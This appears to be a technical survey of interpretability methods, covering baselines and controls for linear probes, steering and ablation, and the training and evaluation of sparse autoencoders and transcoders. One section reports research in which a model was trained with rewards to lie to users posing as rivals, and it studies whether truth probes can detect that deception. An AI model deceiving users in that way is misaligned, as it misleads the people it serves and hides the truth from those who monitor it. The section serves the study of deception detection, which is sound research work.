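The usual text-only baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF, a list of how often each word occurs in a text, with less weight for words that occur in most texts. Several versions are worth trying. For a probe that detects unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests single words, single words plus neighbouring pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, all on the same data splits as the probe. The character sequences did best and became the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026)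 counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the text classifier and a baseline that always predicts the more common class.

*From Encoding to Generation* reports an emotion probe with 63.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. A TF-IDF baseline reached 54.6%, and a probe on the initial token embeddings, before the first layer, reached 54.5%. The later layers therefore account for about 9 points of the probe's accuracy, and the words account for most of the rest.

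The gap is even smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which covers probes for answers that flatter the user. On Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. For sentiment, by contrast, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for TF-IDF, probably because word counts don't capture sarcasm or phrases like "not bad".

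A probe that ties with a word-based classifier on familiar text may still do better on new text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an attention probe on evaluation datasets from other sources. When the two tie, a useful next step is to build a test set in which the class can't be predicted from which words appear.

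### Random classes

Many researchers also shuffle the classes at random and train the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that shuffling reduced accuracy on a three-class task from 0.69–0.91 to an average of 0.332. In the emotion study, accuracy after shuffling was 10.6%. Shuffling is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it is hard to fail. If the classes are random for every example, nothing learned in training can help on new examples, so even a probe that relies entirely on superficial cues will drop to chance accuracy.

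Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a harder test. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

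A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real task was therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any assignment of words to classes. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

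Controls can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control assigns a single random class to each position and measures how much a probe gains from position alone. Another shuffles the real classes among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their results.

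*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks. They rest on the assumption that activations do not contain the random classes, so any success must come from the probe. But activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its random class. A method that extracts information well from activations will therefore do well on the control task and look unselective. The paper's prompting method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to examine a result more closely, but does not refute it.

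### An untrained model

A third comparison keeps the model's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. Any information a probe can decode from this network did not come from the model's training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) The test compares a probe trained on the real model with probes trained on B random versions of it. If k of the random versions do at least as well as the real model, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). For example, if 3 out of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

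The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 random versions of it for comparison. Sentiment probes on 1,000 film-review sentences beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The layers that failed may still contain the information, because even a random network preserves a scrambled record of which words were in the text, and a probe can read much of sentiment and grammar from that record.

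The result also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations, and the randomised versions of the model kept its trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variation predicted) of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after random layers. Trained layers gave slightly better results than random ones at first and clearly better results by the end. The model's layers therefore add some geographic information, but most of what the probe uses was already in the embeddings of the place names.

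### Why random networks are readable

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Each unit of a random network computes an arbitrary non-linear function of the input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and if the network is wide enough, that sum can approximate almost any smooth property of the input, including properties the network has never used.

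They confirmed this in a simulation. They drew two random numbers, scrambled them with fixed cosine functions and fed the result to a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

A probe can therefore succeed in two situations. The property may account for much of the variance in the activations, or it may be one of many functions that can be read from them. To tell these apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also fit a linear map in the other direction, from the properties to the activations. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the activations that this map can predict. In the simulation at a width of 1,024, probes read the two numbers almost perfectly from all three networks, but reverse predictivity differed. It was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights to report the numbers,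 0.78 for the one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the random network.

Reverse predictivity, the share of variance in the activations that a linear map from the properties explains, has a ceiling. A map from r properties produces activations that vary in at most r dimensions, so it cannot explain more variance than the first r principal components do. One test of DINOv3, an image model, used computer-drawn scenes with 12 known coordinates for people and animals. Linear probes predicted the coordinates with an average R² of 0.88. On one of the two drawing styles, reverse predictivity was 0.21, or 35% of the ceiling of 0.61, compared with 5% for the untrained network. On photographs of faces, two trained models reached 28–36% and untrained ones 7–11%.

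By this measure, training adds considerable structure, but the models are still far from the ideal in which the known properties explain most of the activations. Realistic widths are also not close to the theoretical limit. On the same scenes, probes on an untrained DINOv3 reached an average R² of 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-chosen penalty, well below 0.88.

All this evidence comes from vision models, and reverse predictivity may not suit language models. If a model stores thousands of properties, each as a clean direction, any one of them explains only a tiny share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues note that the measure undervalues properties on low-variance or superposed directions. Massive activations make this problem worse. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, so a property unrelated to that direction could not score above 0.001. A low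 score there would be almost no evidence of whether the model represents French. In language models too, however, high probe accuracy alone does not show that the model uses a property as one of its main axes.

A linear probe's failure to find a property is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the model. It may be readable at another layer or token, or by a non-linear probe.

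### Two properties, one set of classes

None of these controls helps when two properties agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite bit.

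A researcher might train a truth probe only on ally conversations, because the model is honest there. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data is identical whichever of the two the researcher wants the probe to detect. In rival conversations the two are always opposite. Scoring the probe on the prescribed answer instead of the truth therefore swaps the positive and negative in every pair that AUROC compares, so the probe's two AUROCs on rival conversations must add up to 1.

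Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was perfectly readable. The first probe scored low because it had been following something closer to the prescribed answer, not because the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

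Aliasing does not always invert a probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes trained on allies reached 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training data do not determine which property a probe will follow.

Retraining the probe for each condition makes the problem worse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and tested two kinds of probe on rival conversations. A single probe, trained once under a separate reference prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low scores could be mistaken for evidence that some prompts suppress the truth. Under one prompt, the retrained and frozen probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on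 the same rival conversations, so validation on ally conversations could not have revealed the problem.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage. More importantly, the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests that a probe can also read a computed result. But reward training never produced reliable deception in that version, so the main finding remains untested there.

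The remedy is to include training examples that have one candidate property but not the other. Marks and Tegmark had done this for truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. The two correlate at 0.85 across their statements about cities, so a probe trained on those alone could be detecting likely text. The correlation is −0.63 across the negated versions ("is not in"), so when the probe is trained on both sets, likely text is no longer a reliable sign of truth. The remedy is harder to apply to deception because it requires examples in which the model is known to be lying, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying has none.

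### Steering and ablation

The tests so far measure only what a probe can read. Testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening along the probe's direction. Let ŵ be w scaled to length 1. Steering replaces x with x + aŵ for some chosen strength a. Ablation replaces it with x − (ŵ·x)ŵ, which removes the part of x along ŵ. If the model uses a probe's direction for French, steering along it should make French output more likely. The results need to be compared with those for random directions, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb the output.

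The direction that best detects a property may steer the model poorly. Jayabahu steered Gemma-2-9B with the probe that had read the true bit perfectly, but this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In another version of Gemma, which was instructed to deceive instead of being trained with rewards, steering with that direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 0.37 and 0.52 on trials where the bit was 1. The direction from the ally-only probe, which detects truth less well, moved the rate between 0.16 and 0.93.

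A more basic problem with ablation is that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Ablation turns the activation into (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry just as accurately. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model reads the first entry, and stays the same if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains it.

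In small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, Jiang found that a probe refitted after the ablation could still read the property in every case he checked. In one network, the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after refitting. Refitting takes almost no compute, so anyone who reports an ablation should do it.

A more thorough method is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. On the odd-or-even task and a second task about combining permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions with the repeated method reduced their accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine out of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most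 4%. The networks therefore did depend on the information the probes had read, although removing a single direction had suggested they did not.

The same held for two larger networks that Jiang fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which lost 71% and 89%. But in most runs with these networks, the property was still partly readable after he removed 256 directions. The method also misses anything the model stores non-linearly. In one small network, linear probes could no longer read the property after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task.

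Rescaling activations before fitting a probe can also make its direction misleading. If a researcher divides each entry by its standard deviation, converting the fitted weights back to the original scale means dividing them by the same numbers, which inflates the weights of entries that barely vary. The activations can then hardly vary along the probe's direction, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Jiang suggests comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and ignoring single-direction results when the first is less than three times the second.

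The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong place to intervene. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%). Ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, although the drop varied a lot between runs.

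## Training or choosing a dictionary of features

Nobody specifies in advance which properties a dictionary's features should represent, so the details of the training objective matter a lot. Whether to train a dictionary at all is also an important choice, because free ones now exist for many open models.

### From activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x with d entries into M feature strengths, where M is usually much larger than d, and then back into an activation:

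1. The encoder computes a score for every feature, p = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. A sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The result, f = σ(p), lists the feature strengths.
3. The decoder adds up the feature directions in those amounts, x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec.
4. The loss compares x̂ with x. Its main term is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², and some variants add a penalty for using too many features.

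Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants together, usually keeping every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower some penalties by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

If x = (1.2, 1.6) and we ignore the constants, a dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds x exactly with one feature of strength 2. A dictionary that contains only the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also rebuilds x exactly but needs two features, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which sum to 2.8. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the pressure towards sparsity favours the first dictionary.

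The direction (0.6, 0.8) may not be one the model uses. The model might instead store "red" along the first axis and "triangle" along the second, and x might come from a text about a red triangle. If the two often occur together, merging them lets a dictionary use one active feature instead of two. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses this example and calls the fault feature composition. Optimizing for sparsity is a stand-in for finding the model's own directions, and it sometimes finds other directions instead.

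### Five ways to make it sparse

The original recipe uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives this standard loss, which for non-negative strengths is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M).

In the example, the penalty is 2λ for the diagonal direction and 2.8λ for the axes. But the penalty also shrinks strengths that should stay as they are. With only the diagonal direction, the loss at strength s is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.4 the strength is 1.8, so the reconstruction is 10% too short.

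λ also controls L0 only indirectly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU dictionaries of 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. A λ of 0.012 left about 1,290 features active per token, and 0.015 left 914. Neither is sparse in any useful sense.

TopK drops the penalty and sets L0 directly. It keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. Because the cut-off is hard, a tiny change in a score can switch a feature on or off, and a feature missing from a TopK list may have scored only slightly too low. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero at one layer of small Pythia models and checked which features the next layer's dictionary then selected. Across five public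 pairs of TopK dictionaries, the selection changed in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in strengths. In a ReLU pair, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

BatchTopK pools the scores of all B tokens in a batch and keeps the kB largest. Tokens still average at most k features each, but a complicated token can have more than a simple one. This makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid that when the dictionary is in use, developers estimate a fixed threshold during training and apply it instead.

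JumpReLU learns a threshold θᵢ for each feature. The strength is pᵢ if pᵢ exceeds θᵢ, and zero otherwise. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. To see what a threshold adds, put all three directions from the example into one dictionary and use each direction as its own encoder weights. The scores for x are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Keeping all three gives (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. A ReLU can switch off the two axes if b_enc lowers every score by 1.7, but this also cuts the third strength from 2 to 0.3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.7 switches off the axes and leaves the 2 alone. TopK with k = 1 gives the same result, while k = 2 also keeps the 1.6 and overshoots to (1.2, 3.2). (In practice the encoder learns separate weights that reduce such overlaps.)

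Penalising the number of active features provides almost no gradient for training, because a slight change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate gradient that treats the jump in the count as smooth close to the threshold. It also replaces the count with a penalty proportional to (‖f‖₀ − L*)², which pulls the number of active features, ‖f‖₀, towards a target L*. A further penalty on features that fire too often can remove every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

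Matryoshka dictionaries, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term instead. The features have a fixed order, and several nested groups must each rebuild the activation without the features that come later:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …,

where x̂ⱼ uses only the first mⱼ features. In the release *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, the groups have 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. Common, general properties should end up in the first groups. A Matryoshka dictionary still needs a sparsity rule, and this release uses BatchTopK.

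### Width, L0 and training tokens

A dictionary's width is its number of features. Most public dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's set of TopK dictionaries, the width is 16 times the activation size for most models. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, that means 65,536 features and about 537 million weights per layer. The dictionaries for all 36 layers together have 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

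L0 is usually between 10 and 150. McDougall and colleagues found that increasing either L0 or width improved reconstruction on Gemma 3 1B but had little effect on label scores. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features linked to a particular behaviour. These are reasonable starting values, but a low L0 can distort the features, as the splitting example below shows.

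Training sets range from about 200 million tokens to 8 billion. Training one dictionary with 537 million weights on 500 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over two hours on a graphics card that performs 200 trillion a second. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over the same tokens takes another 11 hours, so producing the activations takes most of the computing time.

Much less data is often enough for good reconstruction. Li trained dictionaries on two layers of Pythia-70M with 200 million activations, and they left 11% and 16% of the variance unexplained. Public dictionaries for the same layers were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, about 40 times as much data, but had no obvious advantage, leaving 12.5% and 14.8% unexplained. The comparison is imperfect because Li's dictionaries had half as many features but allowed 32 of them to be active at once instead of 16.

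The choice of tokens also affects the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to lie far apart. The spread-out samples gave features with better-scoring labels in 79% of matched comparisons, but they generally made reconstruction worse. Their activations also tend to be longer than average (by 29% in the smallest Gemma-2-2B sample), so the dictionary trains on an unrepresentative sample.

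### Health checks

Explained variance is

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 1, one that always outputs the average scores 0, and a worse one is negative.

Researchers test whether the part missing from a reconstruction affects the model's predictions by replacing the activation with the reconstruction during the model's computation and measuring the next-token loss. The page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, gives results for a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 80 active features per token, the explained variance is 0.75. Substituting the reconstruction raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, whereas replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12.44.

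Benchmarks often report this as the share of the loss recovered, (12.44 − 3.05)/(12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99. The share is close to 1 mostly because zeroing the whole layer raises the loss so much, to 12.44. The rise of 0.11, from 2.94 to 3.05, is more informative. It means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before, on geometric average.

Explained variance differs too much between layers for a single passing threshold to work, so a dictionary is best compared with others at the same layer and L0. For the standard Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, all with an L0 of 40, explained variance is 0.92 after layer 0, 0.72 after layer 14 and 0.75 after layer 24. Massive activations can also inflate the number, as they did for Qwen-2.5-7B.

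A few tokens can also make a dictionary's average error look much worse than its error on most tokens. Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, examined public dictionaries for three layers of the base version of Gemma-4-E4B. Their explained variance was 0.87 to 0.89 on seven short, clean texts, but 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79 on 262,000 tokens of longer text. One token in a thousand accounted for 88%, 59% and 56% of the squared error, and without those tokens the explained variance was about 0.90 for all three layers. The activation vectors at these tokens were not unusually long, so a filter on vector length would have missed them. Checking the error token by token is worthwhile before judging a dictionary good or bad.

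Dead features, which never fire, waste width. They tend to stay dead because they have no effect on the reconstruction and so receive no gradient. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the part of the activation that the live features fail to reconstruct. The Qwen team gave this loss a weight of 1/32 and reported a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries.

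Another remedy is to give dead features new weights partway through training. Tawfeek did this to 7,343 features at layer 21, using encoder weights as large as those of a typical live feature. The reset features displaced others from the BatchTopK selection, and explained variance fell from 0.82 to about 0.74. Making the new weights a fifth as large did not cause such a drop at another layer.

The number of features counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked, so a count is hard to interpret without that number. Tawfeek's layer 7 dictionary had 678 dead features out of 65,536 according to the count kept during training, but 4,342 never fired in a test on 524,000 tokens.

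A dictionary can pass all these checks even if people can't interpret its features. Random directions are also a harder baseline to beat than one might expect.

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model represents every text about a pet with one shared direction, plus a second direction for the kind of animal, dog or cat. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* works out which features a dictionary would learn at different sizes. If the dictionary has one feature for pets, that feature will be mostly the pet direction and will fire on both animals. If it has two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each text then needs only one active feature, but no feature fires on pets in general, which is called feature splitting. With three features, the dictionary can represent pet, dog and cat separately, but each text then needs two active features, so a tight limit on L0 can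 preserve the split even when the dictionary is wide enough for all three.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also shows this happening with words that begin with "a", in dictionaries for Google's text-embedding model Gemini Embedding 2. The table gives the share of words with each of four beginnings that the most general "a" feature detects.

| Features in the dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
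|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general feature. The dictionary with 131,072 features had both the general feature and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that their low L0 caused much of the splitting.

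Absorption is a partial split and harder to notice. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that fires on every word beginning with E except "Elephant". The dictionary has a separate Elephant feature whose direction already includes "begins with E", so leaving the general feature off uses one fewer active feature without making the reconstruction worse. Someone who reads only the general feature's strongest examples will see the "begins with E" pattern but miss the exception.

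In a Matryoshka dictionary, the early groups have to rebuild "Elephant" without help from an Elephant feature in a later group, which pushes the general feature to fire on "Elephant" too. But a narrow group can suffer from hedging, where a property has no feature of its own and parts of its direction leak into features for related properties. In toy models, absorption and hedging pull the encoder in opposite directions. *A bunch of matryoshka saes* therefore lets the later groups influence the early features during training, accepting some absorption to offset the hedging. Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption either. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on small budgets often had less absorption than their 500-million-token reference.

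Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries help. The Matryoshka paper argues that splitting, absorption and composition get worse as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that these problems fade again once both width and L0 are large enough. The "a" example fits both claims, since the general feature gets worse and then improves. But the improvement was found in text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and it is too early to assume the same will happen in a residual stream.

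### Would another run find the same features?

Training starts from random weights, and many different dictionaries rebuild activations almost equally well, so runs with different seeds can learn different features. For example, one run might learn three features for pets and two for wine, while another learns two for pets and three for wine. In GPT-2, massive activations made this mismatch especially severe among the most important features.

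Ghosh and colleagues summarise earlier evidence on how random seeds affect dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds had substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds, so the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it into different features. Li found another cause of the differences when he transferred a map of the connections between features from one seed's dictionary to another's. Much of the map was lost, and the lost part lay on features just below the second dictionary's cut-off.

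Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how serious this is. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries of different sizes. It assumes that a fixed set of true properties exists, and proves that a good dictionary with room for only m of them still recovers the most common ones, provided that L0 is right and no two properties always occur together. The guarantee covers any property whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the properties beyond the m most common. This guarantee is weak. If a property's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of properties covered is proportional to √m, which is only 362 when m is 131,072.

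The measured results look much better than the proven ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts. For one embedding model, 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the other model, 69% did. Common features were more likely to recur than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%.

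Ghosh and colleagues kept dictionary size fixed, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and tried to match each feature one to one with a feature in a dictionary trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary.

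| | Varying the number of features | Varying the training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One vector per text, two embedding models | Residual stream, one vector per token |
| Range | 512 to 131,072 features | 5 million to 500 million tokens |
| Requirement for a match | Feature directions have similarity of at least 0.7 | Encoder weights and feature directions both above 0.7, with the same partner |
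| Result | About 70% of 4,096 features recur in every larger dictionary | 29% of features at 50 million tokens match the reference |

These results are compatible because the second test is stricter and counts every feature, including those for rare properties. A property that occurs once in a million tokens turns up about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million, so a small training run has little chance of finding its direction. A small dictionary trained on plenty of data mostly contains features for common properties, which are the easiest to find again.

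At 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK features passed the looser half of the matching test, meaning that the encoder weights and the directions gave the same partner. Only 2% passed the full test. The stricter half matters because partners can have little in common. In a ReLU dictionary, a feature labelled as medical words, particularly about cancer, had a partner labelled as mathematical expressions and code. By contrast, a feature for comparative adjectives, with an alignment above 0.8, had nearly the same label in both dictionaries.

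Even 29% may overstate the match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which is unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds would probably match less. A second 500-million-token run with a new seed would show how high the figure could go, and therefore how much of the shortfall is due to data.

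The amount of training data should depend on how the dictionary will be used. For reconstructing activations, 25 to 50 million tokens may be plenty. Anyone making a claim about a particular feature should train longer, then check that the feature reappears when training with another random seed.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, y:

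ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Training a transcoder minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² under one of the same sparsity rules. A sparse autoencoder's features describe what is in an activation, while a transcoder's features describe what the MLP layer does to it. The direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear if researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. Researchers can then use multiplication to calculate how one feature contributes to another. This makes transcoders the better choice for studying circuits, the chains of steps by which a model produces an output.

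A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to ŷ. This term handles the linear part of the layer's computation, so the features don't have to. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction at the same L0. They also trained transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers.

### Downloading a dictionary

If a dictionary exists for the right model, layer and recording point, downloading it saves the training run and makes results easier to compare with other people's work. The main public sets are:

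- Gemma 2 and 3. The original *Gemma Scope* remains available for Gemma 2. Its successor, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. It has JumpReLU dictionaries and transcoders for every layer with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and a wider choice, up to a million, at four layers of each model.
- Gemma 4. David Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries date from June 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page.
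- Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* has 256 TopK dictionaries for the base model. They cover the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, plus transcoders, each with 32,000 or 128,000 features.
- Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. *Qwen-Scope* covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with an L0 of 50 or 100. The dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from the instruction-tuned model and all the others from base models.
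- Qwen3-1.7B. In spite of its name, Llama Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026, is for a Qwen model. It combines transcoders with sparse units for attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses both to trace circuits.
- Qwen3.8-27B. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a community project for all 64 layers. Its training text was 110 million tokens of code, and its developer notes that the earlier 50-million-token versions reconstruct the model's written reasoning better.

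A dictionary trained on a base model may fail on the instruction-tuned version, even though the two models share a name. When Tawfeek ran the Gemma-4-E4B dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version, explained variance was −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers. The first figure means that the squared error was about 1,000 times as large as if the dictionary had always output the average. The same dictionaries had scored about 0.90 on the base model once the worst tokens were excluded. After further training on about 25 million tokens from the instruction-tuned model, they scored between 0.81 and 0.87, so even a badly mismatched dictionary can be a useful starting point.

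The easiest safeguard is to measure explained variance and L0 on several thousand tokens of the text one plans to study and compare them with the published values. A large gap often comes from the wrong layer number, a missing normalisation constant, or tokens that the developers left out of training, such as special tokens or, in the case of *Qwen-Scope*, extreme ones. The licence also needs checking. Gemma Scope 2 allows reuse with attribution, but Tawfeek found no explicit licence on the Gemma 4 dictionaries.

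Published dictionaries rarely include a second run with a different random seed, so it is hard to tell whether a given feature would appear again if the dictionary were retrained. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs, but only for its four selected layers and at one combination of width and L0. That combination is the better choice for anyone planning to build on a single feature.

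## Comparing a dictionary with random directions, neurons and plain probes

Training one dictionary of 73,728 features on 500 million tokens takes about 12 hours on an A100 graphics card, and then someone has to label the features. A probe on saved activations trains in seconds, and a model's own neurons need no further training. A dictionary is therefore worth training only if it does something that probes and neurons cannot. It should also clearly beat a dictionary made partly of random numbers, which is surprisingly hard.

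### Random directions on invented data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained four kinds of dictionary with the correct settings for this data, 3,200 features and an L0 of 20.

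When all the directions were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost none. BatchTopK closely matched (cosine similarity above 0.8) only 3 of the 3,200 directions, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four dictionaries then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

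A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having the right directions because it has so many to choose from. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will usually come fairly close to any given activation.
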